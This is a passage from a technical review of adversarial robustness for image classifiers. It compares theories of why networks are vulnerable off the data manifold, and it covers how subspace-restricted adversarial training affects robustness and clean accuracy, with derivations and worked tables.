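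Melamed and colleagues prove this for standard training of two-layer networks. The argument also applies to subspace-restricted training, which updates the network on $x+Uz$, so the gradient becomes $s\,(x+Uz)^\top$. Both $x$ and $Uz$ lie in the subspace, so the off-subspace weights still receive no gradient, however strong the restricted attack is. This holds for any number of later layers and any choice of loss.

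Unrestricted training does change these weights. For a linear classifier with off-subspace weights $w_\perp$, the worst perturbation has an off-subspace part of $-y\varepsilon w_\perp/\|w\|_2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the perturbed input then gives

$$w_\perp \;\leftarrow\; \Big(1-\frac{\eta\,\varepsilon\,|\phi'(m')|}{\|w\|_2}\Big)\,w_\perp,$$

where $m'$ is the margin after the attack and $\phi$ is the loss. In effect, the attack applies weight decay to $w_\perp$. In the earlier example with weights $(3,0,4)$, a budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 shrink the third weight by about 0.6% in the first step. Restricted training leaves it at 4.

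In practice, the off-subspace weights can change for other reasons. The Adam optimiser rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If all the data lie on the line spanned by $(2,1)$, every gradient points along that line, but Adam's first step points along $(1,1)$ or its opposite. This changes the off-subspace weights without making the model any less vulnerable in those directions. In a convolutional layer, each filter is applied to small patches of the image, so the relevant subspace is the span of those patches. On real images, the residual outside the subspace does give the off-subspace weights a gradient, but this gradient only trains them to use the residual for classification, as in the Gaussian model.

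### How large the remaining weakness is

Melamed and colleagues calculate how much damage the untrained weights can do in the two-layer network

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\max(0,\, w_i^\top x).$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted class. The entries of each $w_i$ are initialized from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$. Each $u_i$ is set randomly to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and stays fixed. The data span a subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions outside it.

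At an input $x_0$ in the subspace, let $k$ be the number of active neurons, those with $w_i^\top x_0\ge 0$. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the off-subspace part of the network's gradient has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

The proof adds up the off-subspace weights of the active neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's $u_i$. Only the weights inside the subspace determine which neurons are active, so the off-subspace weights in the sum are still independent Gaussian values. The sum has $\ell$ entries, each with variance $k/(md)$, so its squared length is close to $k\ell/(md)$. The bound uses half of that to allow for random variation. Restricted training never uses the off-subspace weights either, so the same proof applies to it.

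For CIFAR-10 with 98 components, $\ell/d$ is 0.97. If half the neurons are active, the typical length is 0.70 and the bound is 0.49. To first order, an off-subspace perturbation of length about $1.4\,|N(x_0)|$ then flips the prediction.

A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the gradient can change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct one. Writing $\hat w_i$ for the off-subspace part of $w_i$, they move the input along

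$$\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i$$

to turn a positive prediction negative, and in the opposite direction to turn a negative one positive. In high dimensions the random vectors $\hat w_i$ are nearly perpendicular to each other, so this raises the input to every neuron that votes negative and lowers the input to every neuron that votes positive. Following the gradient would be riskier, because it ignores inactive neurons, which could switch on and cancel the effect. The direction is the same for every input in the subspace, so it is a universal perturbation up to its sign and length. The length is at most

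$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that vote against the current prediction.

This theorem guarantees much less than the first-order estimate suggests. If a quarter of the neurons are active and contribute against the prediction, its bound for CIFAR-10 is $46\,|N(x_0)|$, compared with a first-order estimate of about $1.4\,|N(x_0)|$. The proof also requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which at this size limits the network to eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues argue that the perturbation is small because training practically stops once the smallest margin is of order $\ln^2 d$, far below the typical input length of $\sqrt d$. This gap exists for very large $d$, but at $d=3{,}072$, $\ln^2 d$ is 64 and $\sqrt d$ is 55. The theorem therefore establishes the mechanism, but the evidence that it matters at realistic sizes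 comes from experiments.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

Since the off-subspace weights keep their initial values, starting with smaller weights makes them smaller. Dividing all the initial weights by ten divides the off-subspace gradient by ten. Weight decay also shrinks the off-subspace weights, but more gradually. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, they are $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times their initial values after $T$ steps. Weight decay shrinks the weights inside the subspace too, but the loss gradient counteracts the decay there.

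Melamed and colleagues show that shrinking the off-subspace weights by a factor of $\sqrt{2d}$ reduces the gradient there to at most $1/\sqrt d$. An attacker then needs a perturbation about as long as the input. For CIFAR-10 the factor is 78. With a constant step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, weight decay takes about 87,000 steps to shrink the weights this much, or 220 passes through the training set in batches of 128. Ordinary weight decay can therefore work, but short training runs may end before the weights have shrunk enough.

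One experiment tested both remedies on a network with 100 hidden neurons, with both layers trained on seven points along a line in the plane. After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the points, on both sides of the line. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further away. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

A larger experiment measured robustness inside and outside the data subspace separately. It used three-layer networks trained on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. PGD attacks on 200 points then measured how large a perturbation was needed to change the predicted label. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the required perturbation size for off-subspace and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on it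 for attacks inside the subspace.

Restricted training protects the directions that these remedies leave unchanged, so it is natural to combine the two. If the data lie exactly in a known subspace, the trainer can replace the initial $W$ with $WP$, where $P$ is the projection from the equal-optimum argument. Gradient descent then keeps the off-subspace weights at zero. But real images have a residual outside the subspace, which would make those weights grow back, and Melamed and colleagues did not combine their remedies with adversarial training in any experiment.

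### Aligning gradients with the manifold

Another remedy penalises the off-manifold part of the network's input gradient. To first order, a perturbation perpendicular to the gradient has no effect, so a gradient that lies along the manifold protects against small off-manifold perturbations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that this alignment is equivalent to off-manifold robustness.

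The benefit of aligned gradients can be large in simple cases. In a two-dimensional experiment in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), a network trained for alignment kept 75.5% accuracy under a PGD attack that reduced an ordinary network to 0.0%. The benefit was much smaller in *Persistent Classification* (2024), which used MNIST images projected with PCA. Alignment slightly improved accuracy under both the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but adversarial training improved it far more. Combining the two gave a further gain against the fast gradient sign method. Aligned gradients do not protect against attacks along the manifold, so one would expect only a modest gain against unrestricted attacks.

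### Does the weakness disappear with enough training?

Haldar and colleagues object that the untrained weights matter only because training stops early. They rely on an earlier theorem about networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network fits its training data well enough, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution of a maximum-margin problem. In that solution, each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if the inputs lie in a subspace, the weight vectors have no component outside it.

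This is consistent with Melamed and colleagues' result. The off-subspace weights stay the same size while the others grow, so their share of the total tends to zero, but very slowly, because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Take the linear classifier with weights $(a,0,4)$ and the input $(2/3,0,0)$. At $a=3$ the margin is 2 and a perturbation of length 0.40 flips the label. At $a=12$ the margin is 8 and the required length is 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.67. If $a$ starts at zero and the steps are small, reaching $a=12$ takes about 350 times as long as reaching $a=3$. Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights still matter in finite training, but deny that they are the main cause.

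In their own account, the weakness comes from the data. Each example belongs to one of $K$ clusters and has the form

$$x = M\xi + \zeta_r + \omega,$$

where $\xi$ is a signal in $q$ dimensions, the perpendicular unit columns of $M$ place it in the $d$-dimensional input space, and $\omega$ is a small amount of noise. The vector $\zeta_r$ is a random offset shared by every example in cluster $r$, with variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate. Because of the offsets, the clusters lie on parallel sheets instead of in one subspace.

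The maximum-margin weights now contain a combination of the offsets, which more training does not remove. Haldar and colleagues call this part of the weights "volatile biases" because, within a cluster, it adds nearly the same constant to a neuron's input for every example, as a bias would. The constant is harmless on ordinary data, but an attacker can change it by moving an input off its sheet.

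Their main theorem relates this weakness to the dimension gap $g=d-q$. It assumes that the cluster means are nearly perpendicular and that there are few clusters relative to $q$. With high probability, there are label-changing perturbations with lengths of at most the order of

$$\text{off-manifold: } \frac{q}{c\sqrt{K g\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{on-manifold: } \frac1c\sqrt{\frac{q}{K(2+\tau^2)}},$$

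where $c$ is the smaller of the two classes' shares of the clusters. For a fixed $\tau$, a larger gap makes off-manifold attacks easier. However, the theorem's assumptions require $\tau^2$ to be at most of order $q/d$, so $g\tau^2$ cannot grow without limit. When $\tau^2=q/d$, the two bounds end up with the same order. The gap matters more in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where the off-manifold bound is of order $q\sqrt{\ln g}/(cg\tau)$ and tends to zero as $g$ grows.

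Small offsets add little vulnerability to $\ell_2$ attacks. Suppose two clusters with opposite labels lie at $(1,0,0.1)$ and $(-1,0,-0.1)$, and their signal varies only in the first two coordinates. The maximum-margin classifier has weights proportional to $(1,0,0.1)$. An attacker needs a perturbation of length 10.1 to reach the boundary along the third axis but only 1.01 along the first. Volatile biases therefore explain vulnerability to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which spread over many coordinates, better than they explain vulnerability to very short $\ell_2$ attacks.

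### Testing the two accounts

Haldar and colleagues tested their theory on simulated clusters with a 100-dimensional signal in input spaces of increasing size. As the input dimension grew, a smaller share of each unrestricted attack lay along the manifold. Smaller initial weights and weight decay made the networks slightly more robust but left them about as vulnerable off the manifold.

This shows that offsets are enough to cause the weakness, but not that untrained weights are unimportant in general. In both cases, the data were built to fit the explanation that the results support. The simulated data always had offsets, whereas Melamed and colleagues' experiments used data in a single subspace, where smaller initial weights helped a great deal.

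The tests on images do not distinguish between the explanations either. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the number of pixels without adding information, and found that wider borders made networks less robust. But a constant border also adds directions in which the data do not vary, and untrained weights would survive in those directions. They also classified photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23 while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, and the networks became more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Some of that increase follows directly from the larger number of inputs, since the same $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a perturbation five times as long in $\ell_2$ at the highest resolution as at the lowest.

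The two accounts also concern different directions. The weakness Melamed and colleagues describe lies outside the span of all the training data, while the offsets lie inside it, though perpendicular to the directions in which each cluster varies. An attacker confined to the full span of the data could therefore exploit the volatile biases, and training against such an attacker could reduce them. Xiao and colleagues' eigenspace training may miss them because it computes a separate covariance for each class, which subtracts the class mean. If each class is one cluster, this removes the offsets before the method chooses its directions.

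Haldar and colleagues suggest that unrestricted adversarial training works by closing the dimension gap between the data and the input space. The perturbed inputs fill a ball around each example, so they have the full dimension of the input space. By the same reasoning, subspace-restricted training leaves the gap unchanged.

### Codimension and curved manifolds

On a curved manifold, the off-manifold directions vary from point to point, but the number of them stays the same. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls this number the codimension, which is the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension. To withstand every perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold. This tube has the full input dimension even if the manifold is a curve.

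Filling the gap with unrestricted adversarial examples is therefore hard. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube covered by balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around those points approaches zero as the codimension grows. One of their datasets consists of two parallel squares, each 20 units wide, with 450 training points spaced so that every point on the squares is within one unit of a training point. In 100 dimensions, their formula implies that balls of radius 1 around these points fill at most 3.5% of the tube.

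The formula does not prove that adversarial training fails, because a classifier that generalises well can still be right outside the balls. But in the experiments, networks trained on this dataset against unrestricted perturbations of length 1 became easier to fool as the codimension grew. Using 1,682 or 6,498 training points helped. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstood all the same attacks with only 450 training points.

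They also measured the direction of attacks on networks trained to separate two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. The table compares their results with the share expected for random directions, which was calculated for this report.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the off-manifold directions | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
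| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks are much closer to perpendicular to the data manifold than random vectors would be. In high codimension, almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a curve, so the angles are weak evidence about the network. A long enough perpendicular perturbation can also reach a real example of the other class, because the shortest path from one circle to the other leaves the first at a right angle.

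### When neither kind of attack reveals the risk

If a network withstands on-manifold attacks and off-manifold attacks separately, it may still be vulnerable to a combination. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, prove a bound that makes this precise. Let $R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)$ be the share of inputs that an unrestricted attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can get misclassified. $R_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary error rate, while $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{nor}}$ are the shares for attackers who must stay on the manifold or move at right angles to it. For a smooth manifold and a small enough budget,

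$$R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{std}} + R_{\text{nor}}(\varepsilon) + R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon) + \text{NNR}(\varepsilon).$$

The last term, the nearby-normal risk, counts inputs that are safe from both restricted attackers but lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a manifold point that is vulnerable to a perpendicular attack.

The proof considers a successful attack from $x$ to $x'$ and the manifold point $x''$ closest to $x'$. Since $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of both $x$ and $x''$, $x''$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the classifier is wrong at $x''$, an on-manifold attack can move $x$ there. If it is right at $x''$ but wrong at $x'$, $x''$ is vulnerable to a perpendicular attack. On a flat subspace, projection cannot lengthen the perturbation, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ would be enough for the on-manifold term.

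An example shows that the extra term is necessary. The data fill a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and every point has the same label. The decision boundary runs parallel to the segment, more than $\varepsilon$ away, except above and below $n$ narrow intervals, where it comes within $\varepsilon/2$. Each interval is $1/n^2$ wide, so only a fraction $1/n$ of the data is vulnerable to perpendicular attacks. On-manifold attacks always fail, because the classifier is right everywhere on the segment. But for large enough $n$, every point is so close to one of the intervals that a diagonal move of length $\varepsilon$ can cross the boundary. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the on-manifold risk is zero, the perpendicular risk is 1%, and the unrestricted risk is 100%.

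The paper's abstract states that the unrestricted risk can be positive even when both restricted risks are zero. The theorem is slightly weaker, because the perpendicular risk in its example approaches zero without reaching it. If the perpendicular risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal risk drops out of the bound, and $R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)$ is at most $R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon)$. In principle, a network could combine complete protection against perpendicular attacks with restricted training at twice the budget, but a small remaining weakness off the manifold could make this approach fail.

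Zhang and colleagues suggest training only against perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace, but their experiments do not show that this works. They used points in a plane within three-dimensional space, with a single class boundary and a perturbation budget of 0.5. The risk under unrestricted perturbations was 24.7% after ordinary training, 25.0% after perpendicular training and 18.6% after unrestricted adversarial training. Only one direction is perpendicular to the plane, so perpendicular training had little to fix.

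### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how the decision boundary might come to lie so close to the data. Training first moves the boundary towards the data manifold until the two nearly coincide, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Large gradients perpendicular to the manifold make this easier, because they allow even a shallow dimple to give a confident prediction. An attacker then only has to push the input the short distance across the dimple. Shamir and colleagues argue that unrestricted adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends in the boundary, and that these bends explain why such training is harder and can lower clean accuracy.

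Both phases were visible in small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the first phase but is only indirect evidence of dimples.

In the three-dimensional experiment, the data lay in a plane at height 0.5, which does not pass through the origin. Every input has a third coordinate of 0.5, so the weights on that coordinate receive a gradient. The model is therefore consistent with the result that off-subspace weights never change, which applies to subspaces through the origin. In such a subspace, the perpendicular weights could not help to move the boundary, and the boundary's distance from the data would depend on those weights' initial values.

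### Which directions are more dangerous?

Shamir and colleagues also compared PGD attacks along and perpendicular to the manifold. Off-manifold attacks changed the label with perturbations almost as short as those of unrestricted attacks, while on-manifold attacks needed perturbations about four to six times as long. Xiao and colleagues measured something different and got what seems to be the opposite result, with attacks along the top eigenvectors of CIFAR-10 doing more damage than attacks along the bottom ones.

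| CIFAR-10 experiment | Shamir and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold directions | Tangent space of an autoencoder at each image | Top eigenvectors of each class |
| Number of on-manifold directions | 128 | 500 |
| Number of off-manifold directions | 2,944 | 500 |
| Directions in neither group | 0 | 2,072 |
| Measure | Average distance to a label change | Accuracy at a fixed budget |

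In Shamir and colleagues' experiment, the off-manifold attacker could use 23 times as many directions as the on-manifold attacker. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule for random subspaces predicts the effect of this difference alone. The next table gives the length of each restricted perturbation relative to an unrestricted one.

| Dataset | On-manifold, measured | On-manifold, random subspace | Off-manifold, measured | Off-manifold, random subspace |
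|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.64 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.23 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 5.70 | 6.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The number of directions explains most of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the network's sensitivity per on-manifold direction, measured by the squared gradient, was about 0.6 times what it would be in a random subspace. Li and colleagues' measurements imply a ratio between 0.4 and 0.6 for the top 300 principal components. On MNIST, the ratio was nearly 4.

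Xiao and colleagues gave both attackers 500 directions, so their comparison measures sensitivity per direction and leaves out the 2,072 directions in between. The top 500 directions can therefore be more dangerous than the bottom 500 but much less dangerous than all the other directions combined.

A rough calculation shows that the budgets are also compatible. Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks needed an average length of 1.87 on CIFAR-10, whereas Xiao and colleagues' attacks in the top eigenspace succeeded on most images, probably with a budget of 0.5. By the square-root rule, having 500 directions instead of 128 roughly halves the length to 0.95. Unrestricted attacks needed a length of about 0.30 against Shamir and colleagues' network, but 0.113 against Li and colleagues' Wide-ResNet, the type of network that Xiao and colleagues used. Adjusting for this difference as well gives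 a length of about 0.36, which is within the budget.

The autoencoder makes Shamir and colleagues' figures somewhat less certain. They trained it on only two CIFAR-10 classes, and its reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the original images, about four times the length of the on-manifold perturbations. They also calculated the tangent space at the reconstruction, so it may not match the manifold's direction at the image itself.

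After restricted training, the number of directions available to an attacker matters more than the network's sensitivity to each one. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, attacks that avoided all on-manifold directions needed perturbations only 1–3% longer than attacks that could use every direction.

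## Effects on accuracy for ordinary inputs

Restricted training would still be useful if it avoided the loss of clean accuracy that unrestricted training usually causes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that, with enough training data, clean accuracy fell steadily as the perturbations allowed in training grew larger. With little data, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, where it acted like data augmentation.

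Eigenspace training and TART both seemed to raise clean accuracy, with eigenspace training reaching 96.17% on CIFAR-10. These gains are hard to interpret because the baseline for eigenspace training is doubtful and TART lacks a random-half control.

### Training along the manifold of each class

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. If they are right, such examples could also appear in a test set, so training on them should lower test error. More training data should also make them rarer.

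Their synthetic dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Rendering is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to adjust the transformation and move along the exact manifold. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generative model for each class. They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five random starts for each training set size.

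More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, and on FONTS the two tracked each other closely. On-manifold adversarial training substantially lowered the test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. This benefit remained when a learned manifold replaced the exact one. The gain was smaller on handwritten characters and mostly disappeared on clothing. Stutz and colleagues show the test errors only as curves, so the size of these effects is less clear than their direction.

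Random perturbations of the latent code did not help, so the gain depends on searching for difficult examples. When the attacker used shifts, rotations and similar transformations instead of the generator, accuracy improved even on clothing, and by more than when the same transformations were applied at random. The weak result on clothing therefore seems to come from the generator. Xiao and colleagues' table fits this explanation, since latent training raised clean accuracy on the ten-class ImageNet set, where the manifold is exact, but lowered it on CIFAR-10, where the autoencoder blurs the images.

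Unrestricted adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is because the network has to learn to resist noise patterns as well as learn the task. On-manifold training avoids this extra learning, but it did not improve robustness to unrestricted attacks. Combining the two kinds of training gave better accuracy but less robustness than unrestricted training alone.

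The benefit also depended on a separate manifold for each class. With one generator for all classes, perturbations crossed the true class boundaries too often, even after Stutz and colleagues reduced the limit on latent perturbations from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on the resulting examples slightly raised the test error.

### Training along the direction that separates the classes

A restricted attack can lower accuracy even if it never changes the true label. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier. In its model, the first coordinate of each input is $yr/2$, so its sign is the label $y$. The other $d-1$ coordinates are standard Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by at most $\varepsilon < r/2$, which is too little to change its sign.

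There are $n < d-1$ training examples, and the trainer picks the classifier with the largest margin, which is where gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up. With so few examples, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training set, with a margin $\gamma$ of about $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$. Let $a$ be the weight on the signal and $b$ the length of the weights on the noise, with $a^2+b^2=1$. The attack moves every example towards the boundary by $\varepsilon$ along the signal, so the trainer maximises

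$$a\Big(\frac r2 - \varepsilon\Big) + b\,\gamma, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac ab = \frac{r/2-\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

A larger training budget therefore makes the classifier rely less on the only coordinate that carries information. If the attacker has a budget of $\varepsilon'$ at test time, the error is

$$\bar\Phi\left(\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon)(r/2-\varepsilon')}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is again the upper tail of the standard Gaussian distribution. This error rises with $\varepsilon$ for every test budget below $r/2$, including zero, so training lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

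The same model also shows why Stutz and colleagues got the opposite result. Within one class, only the noise varies, so an attacker confined to that class's manifold can move only along the noise coordinates. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, this attacker reduces the noise margin from $\gamma$ to $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so training shifts weight towards the signal. An unrestricted $\ell_2$ attacker reduces the margin of every unit weight vector by the same amount, so the best direction does not change. The table applies these formulas to 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, with $r=4$, $\gamma=4.5$ and a budget of 1 for every attack.

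| Attack used in training | Signal weight relative to noise weights | Clean error | Error under attack along the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 19% | 33% |
| Along the signal | 0.22 | 33% | 41% |
| Along the manifold of each class | 0.57 | 13% | 28% |
| Unrestricted | 0.44 | 19% | 33% |

Whether restricted training helps here depends on how the trainer defines the subspace. Across both classes, the signal has a variance of 4 and each noise coordinate has a variance of 1, so the signal is the top principal component. A trainer who knew the covariance and kept only that component would train against the harmful attack. Fifty examples would be too few to estimate the covariance reliably. PCA within each class never selects the signal, because the signal is constant within a class. This favours class-specific subspaces like those of Xiao and colleagues, although real classes rarely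 separate so neatly into signal and noise.

The harm also occurs only when data is scarce. Once there are more than about $2d$ examples, the noise coordinates usually cannot separate the training set, and the maximum-margin classifier uses only the signal. Training against the signal attack then makes no difference.

Clarysse and colleagues found a similar dependence on sample size in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. One attack brightened or darkened only the bird. Adversarial training against it raised the robust error when there were fewer than 200 images and lowered it when there were more. For an attack that blurred the bird, adversarial training raised the robust error with 20 images and lowered it with 50. In the small samples, adversarially trained networks changed their predictions slightly less often under attack, but they made so many more mistakes on clean images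 that the robust error rose.

Another experiment used small subsets of CIFAR-10, with attacks that placed a black square of 2 × 2 pixels anywhere in the image. Searching more thoroughly for the worst position during training increased the robust error, as the theory predicts. None of these attacks is confined to a linear subspace, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the effects of eigenspace training.

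Gaussian models can also be misleading about accuracy on real data. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a classifier for a simple Gaussian problem can reach perfect clean accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does not produce perfect clean accuracy.

### Which directions cost accuracy to defend

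Tanner and colleagues use their ellipsoid model to compare how much defending different directions reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The ellipsoid used in training has a matrix $\Sigma$, which they call the defence matrix, that gives each direction a weight. Restricted training is the limit in which the weights outside the subspace go to zero. The inputs are Gaussian, and a fixed "teacher" vector $\theta_0$ determines the labels.

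Suppose that $\Sigma$ and the data covariance have the same eigenvectors. Let $\psi_i$ be the variance of the data along direction $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the defence weight. With unlimited data and no weight decay, setting the gradient of the training objective to zero gives the classifier's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_i \;\propto\; \frac{\theta_{0,i}}{1 + c\,\Delta_i/\psi_i},$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the budget and is zero without an attack. Clean accuracy is highest when $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta_0$. Defending a direction therefore lowers accuracy only if it shrinks some useful weights more than others.

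For example, take two equally useful directions with variances of 4 and 0.25, so $\theta_0 = (0.5, 2)$. The next table uses $c=0.25$ for each defence, noiseless labels, and an unrestricted $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.3.

| Directions defended | Clean error | Error under unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33.8% |
| High variance only | 1.0% | 34.6% |
| Low variance only | 10.2% | 26.0% |
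| Both equally | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Defending only the high-variance direction barely changes the classifier, so it preserves clean accuracy but gives no protection. When training defends both directions, almost all of the lost clean accuracy and added protection comes from defending the low-variance one. Uniform protection does well because dividing by $\psi_i$ concentrates its effect on the fragile low-variance directions, so the trainer does not have to identify them.

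Tanner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for inputs with one block of robust features and one block of fragile features. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, uniform weights and weights inversely proportional to the variance both worked well. Their proposition about shifting protection between the blocks seems to have a sign error. As printed, it implies that protecting the robust block more raises the clean error and lowers the extra error from attacks, but their experiments and the formula above show that protecting the fragile block more has these effects.

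If all directions have the same variance and the same defence weight, adversarial training only rescales $\theta$ under the formula, which does not change the classifier's decisions. Tanner and colleagues prove that in this case the differences in both clean and robust error shrink in proportion to $d/n$. The trade-off in their model therefore occurs only when directions differ in variance or defence weight.

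Defending some directions does not reduce clean accuracy. If $\theta_{0,i}=0$, direction $i$ does not help to predict the label, and any weight the model gives it comes from estimation error. Tanner and colleagues tested attacks concentrated on such directions. With a large enough training budget, the attacks stopped causing additional errors, and clean accuracy did not fall. For attacks aligned with the teacher, total error was lowest at a single training budget and rose beyond it.

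When the data lie exactly in a subspace, training can make a model robust to perturbations in every direction outside it without reducing accuracy. Training restricted to the subspace leaves out these directions. In real images, the residual outside the subspace may carry some information about the label, so defending those directions could slightly reduce accuracy.

The penalty on the weights also affects accuracy. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) compare regularisers for linear classifiers and find that matching the regulariser to the attack, by penalising the dual norm of the weights, can improve both accuracy and robustness. The choice of regulariser matters more when data are scarce and perturbations are large. For an attacker confined to the subspace, the matching penalty is $\|U^\top\theta\|_2$, which, unlike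 ordinary weight decay, does not shrink the off-subspace weights.

### When low-dimensional data ease the trade-off

Low-dimensional data can make a classifier both accurate and robust without any restriction on the attacker. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) generate each input from a code $z$ of $k$ numbers:

$$x = \varphi(Wz), \qquad z \sim N(y\mu, I_k).$$

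Here $W$ is a $d\times k$ matrix of full rank, and the function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately, with a slope of at least $c>0$. They study the classifier with the lowest possible clean error and ask how much an unrestricted attack adds to that error. For an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the added error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c\,\sqrt{2\pi}\;\sigma_{\min}(W)},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$.

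The bound is easiest to understand when $\varphi$ is the identity. Changing the code by one unit then moves the input by at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ has at most the effect of changing the code by $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}(W)$. It can change the classification only of inputs whose codes lie within that distance of the decision boundary, and the peak density of a Gaussian limits how many such inputs there are.

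If every input coordinate has unit variance within each class and all singular values of $W$ are equal, then $\sigma_{\min}(W)=\sqrt{d/k}$. With 3,000 input dimensions and 30 latent dimensions, a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon=1$ adds at most four percentage points of error. The added error goes to zero whenever $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d/k}$. In that case, the classifier with the best clean accuracy is also nearly optimal under attack.

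This guarantee depends on how the budget scales with the input dimension $d$. Adding coordinates of unit variance increases the $\ell_2$ norm of the inputs, while the $\ell_2$ budget stays the same. If the budget is instead a fixed fraction of the input's norm, the bound depends on $k$ but not on $d$. The same is true of a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget, for which the bound becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/2\pi}$. In both cases, a low latent dimension still helps, but a larger input dimension does not.

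Low-dimensional data do not protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a classifier that looks only at the first coordinate of the input. However large $d$ becomes, an attack with a fixed budget adds at least a constant amount to its error. For linear classifiers with $\varphi$ equal to the identity, their condition for the added error to vanish is that

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}\cdot\frac{\|\theta\|_2}{\|U^\top\theta\|_2} \;\to\; 0,$$

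where the columns of $U$ span the data subspace. The second factor is the ratio by which confinement to the subspace lengthens the smallest label-changing perturbation, so it grows with the off-subspace weights.

They prove that unrestricted adversarial training satisfies this condition if $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}(W)$ goes to zero, even though the trainer does not know $W$. This happens because unrestricted training removes the off-subspace weights. Restricted training does not remove them, so it can lose this guarantee. The theorem limits only the gap between clean and robust error and does not show that clean error is low. In simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples, the gap also shrank for three nonlinear choices of $\varphi$.

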